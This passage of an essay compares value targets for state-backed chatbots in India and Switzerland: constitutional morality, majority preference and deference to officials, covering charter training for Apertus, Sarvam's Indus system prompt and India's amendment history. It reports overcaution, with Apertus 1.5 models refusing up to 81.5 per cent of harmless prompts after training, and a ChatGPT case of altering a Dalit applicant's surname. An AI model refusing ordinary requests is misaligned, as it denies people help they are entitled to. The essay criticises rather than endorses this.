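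The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The overall figure may overstate how much the participants agreed with the Spec itself, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data. The model may have partly predicted what people would like rather than only applying the written rules. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably affected how the model interpreted the Spec.

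OpenAI then used a researcher and an automated process to draft changes to the Spec. The researcher noticed some things that the automated process missed, for instance that people would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The company reviewed the changes internally, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. In the review, it considered risks that the participants had no reason to think about, such as mass political persuasion. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals were what they had meant.

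In this consultation, the company kept the final decision. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists such exercises among the ways the public can give feedback on a document that the company keeps revising. A ministry could use the same procedure with a better claim to legitimacy if Parliament did the review and published its reasons for each rejection. If officials did the review privately, the public would have no more control than OpenAI's participants had.

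### Models may not follow the principles people like

Writing a charter doesn't ensure that a model will follow it, and the evidence is discouraging for anyone who hopes to train a model on rights. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) first tested which principles lead to the answers people prefer. A small model, Llama 3 8B, was given one principle at a time and chose between two answers that people had already compared. Across 185 principles and 1,800 conversations, the model's choice matched the human one 57.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

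Principles about ethics, freedoms and rights matched human choices better than any of the other five groups of principles. Telling the model what an answer should do, rather than what it should avoid, raised the odds of a match by 27 per cent.

Kyrychenko and colleagues then trained a version of the same model on 58 of Anthropic's principles. For each principle, a judging model compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. A score of 50 per cent means the training made no difference.

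| Principle | How often the trained model's answer fitted better |
|---|---|
| Avoiding aggression | 62.7% |
| Caution about medical advice | 62.0% |
| Respect for human rights | 34.3% |
| Universal equality and rights | 28.7% |
| Ethical sensitivity | 23.3% |
| Average of all 58 | 45.5% |

The charter-trained model did considerably worse on equality and human rights than a model that had never been trained on the charter. The training did make the model much better at handling attempts to misuse it. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models follow specific prohibitions more easily than abstract aims.

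Another possible explanation is that the model mainly learned to be cautious, because the training conversations were all about harmful requests. A cautious answer does little to support anyone's rights. The judging model was also small and may have misjudged the more abstract principles. The best models of 2026 are far more capable than Llama 3 8B and may do better. Still, a ministry shouldn't assume that a model has learned equality just because its charter mentions it.

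The ministry could make the charter more specific, for example by replacing "Respect the equal dignity of women" with "do not help a parent take away an adult daughter's passport". Ambedkar's case for detail applies here too, and the specific wording would probably make the model easier to train. But people seem to respond best to broad, positive principles, so the ministry might end up with one text for public debate and a longer one for the model. Citizens who had voted for the public text could fairly complain that they were never asked about the longer one.

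It is also unclear how consistently different models would apply the same charter. OpenAI says the rankings depend on which model interprets the Spec, and Kyrychenko and colleagues say a different judging model might have changed their results. Neither measured the size of this effect. A ministry could measure it the way it would measure disagreement between panels of human scorers, using several judging models instead of panels.

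### Principles drawn from people's reasons

When people choose between two answers, they can pick the same one for different reasons. Someone who picks a gentle reply to the worried parent may care about the daughter's freedom, or may just dislike being lectured. Developers who infer principles from choices alone can easily guess wrong.

Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, tried to fix this by using reasons that people had written down. Their method has four steps:

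1. A language model turns each written reason, or each general statement of how AI should behave, into one or more principles.
2. Software groups principles that have similar meanings.
3. A language model summarises each group as a single principle.
4. The software scores the results and keeps the best ones. It scores principles from reasons by how well they predict people's original choices, and principles from general statements by how closely the members of the group agree.

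The reasons came from a dataset in which people explained why they preferred one answer to another. The general statements came from PRISM, a survey by Kirk and colleagues of people in 75 countries. Fairness came up in 11.5 per cent of the PRISM statements but only 0.7 per cent of the reasons, and safety came up in 10.7 per cent of the statements but only 2.5 per cent of the reasons. When people compare ordinary answers, they mostly notice whether the answer is correct and to the point. A ministry that relied on such comparisons would collect very little about equality, even from people who care about it a lot.

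Bell and colleagues made a charter of ten principles, half from each source, and compared it with a ten-principle charter that a language model had inferred from choices alone. They recruited 101 people, none of whom had supplied any of the principles, to judge the results. Of the 51 who compared the whole charters, 41 preferred the charter drawn from both sources for their own use, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States.

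The other 50 rated single principles without seeing the charters they came from. They showed no significant preference for principles from the new charter, and rated the older charter's principles as slightly fairer. People evidently judge a charter partly by what it covers and how its parts fit together. This is a problem for Huang and colleagues' approach, in which people voted on one statement at a time. A charter made up entirely of popular statements can still leave out something that most people would notice was missing if they read the whole text.

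The researchers also trained a model on each charter. The two models had almost the same scores on standard tests of knowledge and social bias, but they responded differently to 100 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11 per cent of replies from the model with the new charter and 37 per cent of replies from the other. A ministry that relied on the standard tests would have missed this difference.

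Bell and colleagues stress that their method produces only candidate charters, which the people affected should discuss and ratify. This seems right, and it limits how much legitimacy the method can provide. A language model rewrote what people had said, software discarded most of it, and nobody who wrote a reason saw the principle it became. Caputo argues that the public can understand and debate a written charter more easily than a mass of crowdworkers' choices. That is true of these charters too, but only if the debate takes place.

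### The missing experiment

None of these experiments directly compares the two targets. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one on a country's constitutional principles and the other on what most of its people prefer, and compare their answers. Huang and colleagues came closest in design because they changed only the charter, but they compared the public's charter with a company's, and they selected statements by agreement across groups, not by majority. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used India's Constitution but had no model trained on Indian opinion for comparison.

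A good version would need at least four models. If researchers compared only a charter-trained constitutional model with a preference-trained majority model, they couldn't tell whether a difference came from the values or from the training method. They could separate the two like this:

| | Charter training | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| **Constitutional principles** | Constitutional lawyers write the charter | Constitutional lawyers choose between answers |
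| **Majority preference** | The charter contains principles that most Indians support | A random sample of Indians choose between answers |

All four models would start from the same open model and train on the same prompts, with the same number of judgments and the same limit on how far they could move from their starting behaviour. The limit has to be the same because it affects how much preference training exaggerates a majority. Interviewers would read the answers aloud in people's own languages and ask which one a *government's* chatbot should give.

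Most test questions should be ones on which the targets might conflict. The researchers could write several hundred versions of the marriage, couple and temple questions and similar cases, and keep them out of the training. They would need roughly 400 questions to reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points between two models. They should also train each model several times with different random seeds and different judging models. If two runs on the same charter differed as much as the constitutional and majority models did, the choice of target would matter less than chance.

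They could then measure several things:

- whether lawyers who don't know which model wrote an answer find its statement of the law correct;
- how often a new random sample of Indians prefers each model's answer;
- whether a model describes the same rights however many people it is told disapprove;
- whether people who dislike an answer still think it acceptable for a public chatbot to give.

The last measure comes closest to measuring legitimacy, and the researchers should report it separately for the people most affected. An answer to the marriage question that satisfies 80 per cent of parents but few unmarried daughters should not count as a success just because the sample contained more parents.

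The comparison between the two majority models may be the most informative, since Indians tend to support equality in general but are much stricter about particular marriages. If the models trained on their principles and on their choices gave the worried parent different advice, much of the conflict between constitutional morality and majority preference would lie within public opinion itself. A ministry that wanted to follow the majority would then have to decide whether to follow the majority's principles or its choices.

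## What state-backed models have done in practice

State-backed chatbots meant to reflect national values launched in Switzerland and India between September 2025 and February 2026.

Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Switzerland's Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. USI's *Apertus* (2025) records that the Swiss Confederation funded and supported the work, which makes Apertus a state-built model. Its developers published almost everything about it, including the charter they used in training. Sarvam, a private company, built India's Indus with public support for computing. The most specific evidence about Indus's values is a system prompt that appeared online in February 2026.

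### A charter from Swiss constitutional values

*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Apertus and prints its model charter, the Swiss AI Charter. The charter's 11 articles contain 68 clauses and take up a little more than two pages. Its drafters wanted it to express Switzerland's constitutional values, which they say include neutrality, consensus-building, federalism, multilingualism and respect for cultural diversity.

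Most of the charter sets out principles that would suit a chatbot in any country, such as accuracy, courtesy, honesty about being an AI and refusal of dangerous requests. Article 7, on collective decisions, is the most recognisably Swiss. It favours consensus over winner-take-all outcomes, local solutions over central ones, and "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts".

That describes a political culture more than a body of constitutional law. The charter cites no provision of the Swiss Constitution. Under it, the model should distinguish the defence of fundamental rights from partisan positions, but the charter doesn't list those rights. A preference for gradual change is itself a political position. Swiss men voted down women's suffrage in 1959 and accepted it in 1971, and the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden refused it until the Federal Supreme Court overruled the canton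 in 1990. A model that followed Article 7 that year would have had a reason to tell the canton's women to be patient, even though the Constitution's equality guarantee supported their claim.

The charter does better on conflicts between values, which the American public's charter left the model to resolve. Under Article 5, the model should admit the conflict openly, avoid irreversible harm, and prefer the least invasive option that still achieves the essential aim. A model following it would have good grounds to steer the worried parent towards a conversation rather than a locked door. Article 8 helps less because it protects "individual and collective agency", so the daughter could invoke her individual agency and her family their collective agency.

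### Sorting out the controversial questions

For the first version, the developers scored answers against the charter only when a prompt was controversial. A ready-made reward model, trained on 26 million preference pairs, scored the other answers. The developers also drew 226 of the roughly four million example answers from the charter and put a summary of it in the recommended system prompt.

This division makes sense, since constitutional principles and public opinion conflict on only a small share of prompts. To sort the prompts, the developers used Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It rated each prompt from 0 to 3 by how much the answer would depend on a person's ideology. A multiplication problem scored 0, and a question about whether parents may withdraw children from parts of the curriculum scored 3. With additions from two other collections, the controversial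 set came to 72,698 prompts, about 16 per cent of the total.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues checked the sorting against 800 labels from volunteers at the two universities. Qwen matched the human labels 73 per cent of the time with the best of four sets of instructions, and 67 per cent with the worst. Any two volunteers gave the same label 66 per cent of the time, and the volunteers were unanimous on only 52 per cent of the prompts. So 73 per cent is probably about as good as anyone could expect, and the main problem is that people have different ideas of what counts as a disagreement.

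The prompts that the sorting misses may matter more than its average accuracy. If two men ask which documents they need to rent a flat together, the question looks routine, so it would go to the general reward model and no one would check the answer against the charter's clause on discrimination. The controversial set also included prompts that aren't really matters of opinion, such as a request to flood online forums with false claims about vaccines.

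### How the judging model scored answers

For the controversial prompts, training worked like this:

1. Five open models wrote answers. They often played invented characters from a collection of 200,000, so that the answers would cover many points of view. Apertus wrote ten answers of its own.
2. Qwen3-32B read the whole charter, the question and one answer, and rated the answer from 1 to 9.
3. The developers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Qwen gave each. If it put 70 per cent on a rating of 7 and 30 per cent on a 5, the score was 6.4.
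4. Qwen compared the five best answers in pairs to put them in a more reliable order.
5. Training then made Apertus more likely to give the answers that ranked highly against its own ten.

Qwen read all 11 articles at once, so a drafter could not tilt the result simply by stating one value seven times, as was possible in Anthropic's original method. But its instructions ended with "Don't think or explain. Answer with only the number." The developers had numbered every clause so that a judge could base its ratings on the text, but they did not ask Qwen to cite any clause. If Qwen preferred an answer that sided with the parent, nobody could find out whether it was relying on Article 7, Article 8 or something it had learned from internet text.

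The last step can make small preferences large. The developers did not train on the scores themselves. They used each answer's rank:

R = (number of Apertus's ten answers that score no higher) / 10

An answer that matches or beats eight of the ten gets 0.8. Suppose that every answer to the temple question scored between 6.0 and 6.1 because the charter hardly distinguishes between them. Their ranks would still run from the bottom to the top of the scale. In theory, the best solution has the same form as in ordinary preference training, with the rank R as the reward and a regularisation weight that averaged about 0.03. At that weight, one extra place in the ranking would make an answer about 28 times as likely relative to its neighbour. Real training stops far short of that, but a slight leaning in the judging model still has the most effect on questions where the charter gives it the least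 guidance.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the judge by having Qwen make a good answer steadily worse, adding factual errors, typos and contradictions, and then checking whether the judge ranked the versions correctly. This is a fair test of whether a model can recognise a bad answer. It doesn't test how the model interprets "collective agency", since an answer that favours the parent and one that favours the daughter can both be free of these faults.

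Schlag (2026), in *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, a talk by one of the leaders of Apertus, argues that whoever trains a model decides its values and refusals, and that outsourcing AI concentrates this power in foreign hands. By that reasoning, Alibaba had some part in deciding Switzerland's values. (The slides credit "a diversity" of open models with the judging, but the technical report names only Qwen3-32B for the charter scores.)

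### What 163 residents agreed to

The developers also asked people in Switzerland about the charter, which is more than most AI companies have done. They recruited 163 residents through a laboratory at ETH Zurich and Prolific, an online survey service. About 88 per cent, or roughly 143, passed a basic attention check. Each person read the articles in random order and said how far AI chatbots should follow them, from "always" to "always not".

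Among people who either agreed or disagreed with an article, an average of 97.3 per cent agreed. The lowest figure was 92.6 per cent, for Article 6, which stops the model from acting as a licensed doctor or lawyer. When people who answered "neutral" or "unsure" are included in the total, average agreement is still 90.8 per cent, and the lowest figure is 86 per cent, for the article on long-term thinking and sustainability.

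The survey can't establish that the charter "captures shared Swiss values", though Hernández-Cano and colleagues take the results as evidence that it does. Without a comparison group, the survey can't show which values are Swiss, and people in Portugal or Kerala would probably also want a chatbot to be accurate and prevent harm. The sample was small and came from people who sign up for studies. Respondents also had to accept or reject each article as a whole, so someone who liked consensus but disliked the clause against abrupt change couldn't say so.

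The larger gap is that nobody rated an answer to a disputed question. In 2009, 57.5 per cent of Swiss voters approved a constitutional ban on new minarets. Suppose a Muslim association asks Apertus for help with a campaign to repeal it. Two residents who both said that chatbots should "always" communicate respectfully might disagree completely about how warmly the model should respond. The charter's own sources also conflict, because the Constitution's text and the majority's vote support the ban, while the charter's clause on discrimination arguably counts against it.

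The results of a second survey task suggest this problem. When people ranked the articles by importance, they put verified facts and sound reasoning clearly first. They ranked collective decision-making, the most Swiss article, among the lowest, along with the article on resolving value conflicts. They seem to have been thinking about ordinary use, in which wrong facts are a more common nuisance than conflicting principles. The developers could learn more by showing residents two answers to the minaret question and asking which one fits the charter. They could then check whether Qwen chose the same one.

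### What version 1.5 changed

Apertus 1.5 came out on 24 July 2026. Public AI, which hosts Apertus internationally, gave the charter a new name, the Apertus Charter, in its announcement *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), and stated that the release "strengthens adherence" to it. The first report had promised to open the charter to revision by the public and other institutions, but the wording seems not to have changed, since *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) still refers readers to that report for the text. Schlag's slides from May present the charter as the team's own view, calling it "our current view" of how models should behave.

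In the new charter stage, a newer Qwen model reads Apertus's answer alongside the charter and writes advice on improving the answer. The developers then calculate how probable each word of the answer would have been if Apertus had seen the advice first, and train Apertus to match those probabilities without seeing the advice. Written advice is better than a numerical score because a person could read it and object.

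The team used 8,354 safety prompts in this stage. It also tried prompts from PRISM, but the safety prompts produced better charter scores. The team therefore applied the charter mostly to harmful requests, and less to political and moral disagreements.

Only the smaller of the two models, with 8 billion parameters, went through this stage before release. The larger one, with 70 billion, got worse at mathematics in early trials, so the developers left the stage out. They later traced the fault to inconsistent settings between two training runs. Xu and colleagues report how well each model followed the charter after each stage:

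| After this stage | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 33.4% | 41.7% |
| Training on tasks with checkable answers | 34.3% | 50.9% |
| General preference training | 56.8% | 72.2% |
| Charter training | 66.7% | Not in the release |

The larger model scored higher without charter training than the smaller one did with it. For both models, the biggest gain came from general preference training, which rewarded qualities such as helpfulness and did not use the charter. One explanation is that the charter mostly describes a good assistant, so any training that produces a good assistant raises the score. If so, a high score is weak evidence of how the model handles the clauses that people might dispute. Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the page that accompanies the smaller model, refers users to the charter for the principles that "govern the responses of the models",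 which overstates the charter's influence on the larger model.

The same stages made both models much more cautious. On a test of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the smaller model refused 3.6 per cent after learning from example answers and 81.5 per cent by the end of training. The larger model went from 2.9 to 67.6 per cent. Xu and colleagues warn that some of the prompts deserve a refusal, and most of the increase came before the charter stage. But refusing harmless requests is a serious fault in a public service, because a request that looks suspicious may be urgent, as when a daughter asks how to leave home without her father finding out.

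Because Apertus is open, anyone who disagrees with a principle can see what to change and retrain the model, as Xu and colleagues point out. The charter stage took two hours on 128 processors, so an Indian ministry could afford to repeat it with an Indian charter. Swissinfo's *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports more than a hundred derivative versions, including work by Singapore's SEA-LION project. Developers who adapt the model without retraining its values will pass on a Swiss preference for careful steps, whether or not their users share it.

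### Sarvam's Indus and its system prompt

Sarvam built two language models from scratch in India with computing resources from the government's IndiaAI Mission, according to Business Today's *Sovereignty matters in the age of AI and geopolitical conflicts* (2026). It launched Indus, a chat service, around the time of the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Indus is therefore state-backed rather than state-built. In Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment* (2026), Sarvam co-founder Vivek Raghavan describes sovereignty as a long-term need. Northeast Herald's *Battle of the bots* reports that Sarvam was working on "alignment for the Indian context", which could refer to anything from spelling to politics.

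Sarvam's published system prompt instructed the model to be proud of India, to treat the findings of Indian courts and commissions as authoritative, and not to adopt foreign descriptions of violence between religious communities. Sarvam may have changed these instructions since.

The post that published the prompt also compared Indus with other models, but it relied on single answers, and a language model's wording varies from one attempt to the next. If two identical models each call an event a "riot" half the time and a "pogrom" the other half, single answers from them will differ in half the comparisons. A proper test would ask each model each question many times. It would also run Sarvam's model with and without the prompt, since the model may have learned the same habits in training. The text of the prompt shows what its writer wanted much more reliably than the comparison shows what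 Indus does.

It is also unclear whether any official wanted this. The Press Information Bureau, the government's publicity office, says Sarvam's products are designed to support public services and reports that the Union minister Amit Shah has praised the company. This shows that the government approves of Sarvam, but not that it helped shape the prompt. A company that depends on public computing power has its own reasons to avoid offending the people who provide it.

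### Deference to the state as a third target

The instructions about courts, commissions and foreign descriptions in effect set their own value target, which is to give the view of the country's official institutions when people disagree.

Deferring to courts and commissions has some merit. Judges and commissions hear witnesses and examine documents, while a foreign newspaper may have sent one reporter for two days. A model that repeats American or British labels for Indian events is also deferring to someone else's judgment. On questions about what the law is, deferring to courts is correct. A model that told two men they could marry in India because most Indians approved would be misinforming them.

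Deference to official bodies becomes a different target from constitutional morality when it extends to what the model may criticise. Grote's definition of constitutional morality, which Ambedkar borrowed, combines obedience to authorities with unrestrained criticism of them. A deferential model keeps the obedience but loses most of the criticism. Deference also differs from the judges' version of constitutional morality, which uses the Constitution's values to test what official bodies do. A model that used *Koushal*, the 2013 ruling that restored the ban on gay sex, as its frame would have had no basis for calling the ruling a mistake, although several judges of the same Court criticised it in 2017.

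The marriage question has a similar history. After a Kerala court annulled Hadiya's marriage in 2017, a deferential model could have told the worried parent that a father may have an adult daughter's marriage annulled. The Supreme Court rejected that view in 2018. A model that reasoned from the right to personal liberty might have told the parent from the start that a father may not do this, while reporting that the Kerala court had held otherwise.

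Deference also differs from majority preference. On same-sex marriage, a deferential model would have followed the Supreme Court in 2023 rather than the majority that Pew found. The instruction to be proud of India is closer to popular feeling, since most Indians would probably say they are proud of their country. But they might still want a chatbot to tell them when Indian officials have failed.

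Official bodies also disagree with each other. Justice B. N. Srikrishna's commission on the Bombay riots of 1992–93 blamed the Shiv Sena party for much of the violence, and the state government, which the party then led, rejected the report. A model that follows commissions would therefore give a different answer from one that follows the government. After a train fire at Godhra killed 59 people in 2002, an inquiry set up by the railway ministry called it an accident, and a commission set up by Gujarat's government called it a conspiracy. Courts later ruled against the first inquiry's appointment and convicted people of the conspiracy. A rule that puts courts first would settle that case, but the published instructions, as described, list courts and commissions together without putting either first.

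Deference is fairly easy to specify where a court has ruled, because anyone can look up the judgment. Of the three tests, it does worst on legitimacy, because voters choose governments partly by judging how officials behaved, and a chatbot that treats the officials' own account as authoritative makes that harder. The model's target would also change whenever an institution changed its position, and there would be no separate standard for telling whether the institution had corrected a mistake or given in to pressure.

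A better rule would have the model attribute every description of communal violence to its source, whether the court, the commission, survivors, Indian journalists or foreign governments, and explain what evidence each relied on. This rule would not depend on any foreign authority. The reported prompt sorts descriptions partly by nationality, which is a poor guide to their accuracy.

### China's rule on core socialist values

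China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". The same article forbids content that incites people to subvert state power or damages the country's image. It also requires providers to prevent discrimination, including by ethnicity, belief and sex.

China's official list of core socialist values has twelve items, including democracy, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law and patriotism. Several of these words also appear in the Preamble to India's Constitution. China's Constitution has included the core socialist values since 2018, so a Chinese developer could truthfully describe a model that follows them as aligned with constitutional values.

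India and China differ in who decides what the words mean. In India, a citizen can argue in court that the government has violated equality, and sometimes wins. In China, the Communist Party has the final say, and a model that used "democracy" to criticise the Party would be breaking the rule requiring it to uphold democracy. A model that follows a charter of admirable values can therefore still defer to the institution those values are supposed to restrain, if that institution also controls their interpretation. An Indian ministry that wrote a charter of constitutional values and reserved the right to decide what they required would have moved some way towards China's arrangement.

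The comparison with Indus is limited because China's rule binds the whole industry, while the Indus prompt belonged to one product and Indians can use many others. But the Chinese rule is public, so people at least know it exists, while most users of a chatbot never see its system prompt.

The rule also matters for Apertus because its developers used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to judge answers, and Alibaba has to follow the rule when it offers Qwen to the public in China. This doesn't show that Qwen3-32B judged Swiss answers by socialist values. The rule would hardly matter on a question about recycling, but it might on one about protest or secession. The developers could check whether the rule affected the scores by having judges from several countries score the same answers against the same charter.

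### What India's official documents ask for

The Indian government's published principles are much milder than the Indus prompt and don't include national pride or deference to official findings. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology released the India AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. They list seven principles: trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; systems that people can understand; and safety, resilience and sustainability.

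A ministry could not use the guidelines to decide what principles its chatbot should follow, which is understandable because they address the whole industry. "People first" does not settle whether the parent or the daughter comes first. "Fairness and equity" could support either women's entry to Sabarimala or equal respect for a temple's customs. A developer could probably claim to comply whether its model followed constitutional morality, majority preference or the Indus prompt.

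BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, is closer to a state-built developer than Sarvam is, because it is a publicly funded project of public institutions. In Shaastra, an IIT Madras magazine, a researcher named Ramakrishnan (presumably Ganesh Ramakrishnan, who leads BharatGen) argues that sovereign AI should reflect "India's own philosophical traditions and social realities" rather than a translation of someone else's.

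This is a reasonable complaint about models that learn about India from American websites, but as a value target it has the same difficulty as "the country's values". India's traditions include both texts that rank people by birth and a long line of thinkers who attacked them. Ambedkar publicly burned one such text, the *Manusmriti*, in 1927. "Social realities" are even harder to use as a target. Interfaith marriage is rare, and a model should know that, but its rarity is no reason to discourage the daughter.

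Shaastra also describes how companies that collect speech for Indian language models work with charities, self-help groups and district officers to recruit people who record their local dialects. These people are not currently asked for their opinions, but a ministry could use the same network to find a panel for judging a model's answers, including people who speak no English, whom PRISM left out. The panel would need safeguards, since a farm worker may not speak freely if a district officer recruited her.

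### Caste bias that nobody asked for

Caste bias in foreign models gives India a reason to want its own. In October 2025, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is huge in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias* reported a test in which GPT-5 filled in a blank in each of 105 sentences by choosing between a dominant and an oppressed caste. The model chose the stereotype 76 per cent of the time, for example by making a learned man a Brahmin. The article also reported that ChatGPT, while polishing an application for the sociologist Dhiraj Singha, changed his surname, which signals that he is Dalit, to the high-caste name Sharma.

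These sentences are a better test than the news extracts behind the AMBEDKAR bias score because nothing in them identifies the caste, so a model's guess can't be explained by its knowledge of the facts. OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 several times since then, so the figure may not hold for its current models.

OpenAI's model absorbed the association between learned men and Brahmins from text, much of it written by people with the education and leisure to write. OpenAI presumably never chose it. Popular morality entered the model by default, without a poll to support it. Constitutional principles are clearly the better guide here, since Article 17 abolished untouchability and Article 15 bans caste discrimination by the State.

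But building the model in India would not remove the bias, because Indian developers train on Indian text, which also contains caste bias. An instruction to be proud of India might make matters worse. If a Dalit student asks whether she is likely to face discrimination at a university, a model with that instruction may tell her about Article 17 and leave out the discrimination other students have faced. Sarvam could test this by asking its model a few hundred similar questions, with and without the instruction, and having Dalit readers compare the answers.

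## How each target changes over time

Apertus kept the same charter from its first version to version 1.5, but a public model that runs for decades will outlast some of the laws and opinions from the year it was trained. Anantam IAS (2026), a coaching firm for civil-service candidates, counts 106 amendments to India's Constitution between January 1950 and April 2026. The United States has amended its constitution 27 times in about 250 years, according to *Constitutional Amendments and India's Political History* (2026). Neither count includes changes that judges make by interpreting the same words differently.

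### Article 368

Article 368 of India's Constitution sets out how to amend it. In each House of Parliament, a bill needs the votes of more than half of all the members and of at least two-thirds of those present and voting. The President must then assent. On some subjects, at least half of the state legislatures must also ratify the bill first. (An ordinary majority is enough for a few matters, such as state boundaries.)

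The 132nd Amendment Bill, now before the states, shows the effect of requiring a two-thirds majority. It would raise the maximum size of the Lok Sabha, the lower house, to 850 seats. An earlier version won a simple majority on 17 April 2026, by 298 votes to 230, but failed because it was 54 votes short of two-thirds. The new bill passed the Lok Sabha on 1 December by 363 to 166, ten votes more than it needed (IANS, *Rajya Sabha*, 2026). The upper house passed it two days later by 177 to 65 (Bakshi, *Constitution 132nd Amendment Bill On Delimitation Crosses Rajya Sabha By 177-65*, 2026). It now needs approval from 14 of the 28 state legislatures, and the ruling alliance governs 20 states (Sultan, *Delimitation Bill gets Parliament nod*, 2026).

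This bill needs the states' approval because it changes their representation in Parliament. IANS's *Rajya Sabha asks states to ratify constitution 132nd Amendment Bill 2026* (2026) lists the other subjects that need it, including the election of the President, the higher courts, the division of powers between the centre and the states, and Article 368 itself. The fundamental rights in Part III are not on the list, so Parliament does not need the states' consent to change them, even to redefine equality.

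The meaning of equality in India's constitution has changed several times. The 103rd Amendment of 2019 allowed a 10 per cent quota for "economically weaker sections", according to Ease My Prep's *Eight Constitution Amendments Enacted in the Last Twelve Years, Government Informs Parliament* (2026). A poor student from a caste outside the existing quotas, who had no claim to a reserved college place in December 2018, could have had one a month later. A model that had learned the equality articles in 2018 would then have been wrong about whether that student could claim a place.

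Large majorities make it easier to amend the constitution, but governments can do so without them. The Lok Sabha of 1971–77, in which the Congress party held 352 of 521 seats, passed 19 amendments, more than any other. The Lok Sabha of 1999–2004 passed 14, although no party or coalition held two-thirds of its seats.

### The 42nd Amendment and the basic structure

In 1951 India's Supreme Court allowed Parliament to amend fundamental rights under Article 368, but in 1967 it ruled six to five that Parliament could not. Parliament responded with the 24th Amendment of 1971, which changed the article's heading from "Procedure for amendment of the Constitution" to "Power of Parliament to amend the Constitution and procedure therefor". The new text let Parliament add to, vary or repeal "any provision".

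In *Kesavananda Bharati* (1973), judges considered the new text and held, by seven votes to six, that Parliament may amend any provision but may not destroy the Constitution's basic structure. Judges have since counted judicial review, secularism and free elections among the features of that structure, but they have never issued a complete list. A publication of the Parliament of India (2008) calls the doctrine a "judicial innovation" and notes that the basic features are not finite.

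Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government tried to end the doctrine during the Emergency of 1975–77, when it jailed opponents and censored the press. In November 1976, Parliament passed the 42nd Amendment, which added two clauses to Article 368 (reproduced in LatestLaws' *Article 368 Constitution of India*). One barred courts from questioning an amendment "on any ground", and the other declared "no limitation whatever" on Parliament's power to amend. If the clauses had survived, two-thirds of Parliament could have abolished the equality guarantee, and no court could have reviewed the change.

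Voters removed the government in March 1977, and the next Parliament repealed much of the amendment. In *Minerva Mills* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down the two clauses. They still appear in printed copies of the Constitution, usually footnoted as invalid. A model trained on the text without the footnote might wrongly tell a user that courts cannot review amendments.

Part of the 42nd Amendment is still in force, including the words "socialist" and "secular" that it added to the Preamble. The Preamble is one of the two places where Justice Nariman found the content of constitutional morality, so a charter based on his reading would rely partly on words that Parliament added while many opposition leaders were in prison.

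The basic structure doctrine gives judges the final say on amendments, and they have not always used their powers well. In 1976 four of five Supreme Court judges held that people detained during the Emergency could not ask a court to examine their detention. The Court did not overrule that decision until 2017. It has also used the doctrine to protect its own power. In 2015 it struck down the 99th Amendment of 2014, which had set up a commission to appoint judges, and this left senior judges choosing their own colleagues.

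### When the text stays the same

A constitutional amendment has a number, a date and a recorded vote. A new interpretation also has a date, but it leaves the text unchanged. India's Supreme Court, for example, read the same articles in opposite ways in *Koushal* and *Navtej Singh Johar*. If a model's charter had quoted those articles word for word, the quotations would still have been accurate after the 2018 ruling in *Navtej Singh Johar*, so the people maintaining the charter might not have noticed that the model's answers were out of date.

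One interpretation can also affect unrelated questions. Hindustan Times' *Muslim inheritance challenge may hinge on Sabarimala verdict* (2026) reports that petitioners argue inheritance rules discriminate against Muslim women, partly by giving them smaller shares than men. The Supreme Court suggested waiting for the nine-judge ruling on the Sabarimala reference. A decision about the word "morality" could therefore change how a model should answer a Muslim woman's question about her inheritance.

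India's Parliament can reverse a court's interpretation of the constitution if it has the votes. In 2021 the Supreme Court read the 102nd Amendment as taking away the states' power to identify backward classes for their own quotas. Parliament restored that power within months through the 105th Amendment. A model that learned the law between the ruling and the new amendment would have described a rule that was soon reversed.

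### How fast opinion moves

India lacks a long series of surveys that ask the same question about marriage or gay relationships in the same way. The closest are two Pew surveys that asked whether society should accept homosexuality. In 2014, 15 per cent of Indians said yes, and in 2019, 37 per cent did. That is an average rise of more than four points a year, but two surveys can't show whether the change was steady. The Court decriminalised gay sex in the period between the surveys, and the figures don't show whether the ruling changed people's minds or opinion was already shifting.

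Gallup first asked Americans about marriage between Black and white people in 1958, when 4 per cent approved. By 2021, 94 per cent did, an average rise of about 1.4 points a year, although the question's wording changed. When the US Supreme Court struck down bans on interracial marriage in 1967, about a fifth of Americans approved of such marriages, and approval did not pass 50 per cent until the 1990s. A model that followed the majority would have advised couples against these marriages for roughly thirty years after the ruling.

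Public opinion can also change before the courts do. Gallup found 27 per cent support for same-sex marriage in 1996 and a majority by 2011, four years before the Supreme Court required every state to allow it. Support reached 71 per cent in 2022 but fell to 68 per cent in 2025, mostly because Republican support declined. Since opinion can reverse, a developer can't reliably train a model on where it seems to be heading.

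US abortion law has changed much faster than public opinion. In 2022 the Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* after 49 years, though the constitution's text had not changed. In both 1975 and 2022, about half of Americans told Gallup that abortion should be legal only under certain circumstances. A model that followed the Court would have changed its account of a woman's constitutional rights on the day of the ruling, while a model that followed the majority would hardly have changed.

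### How training adds its own drift

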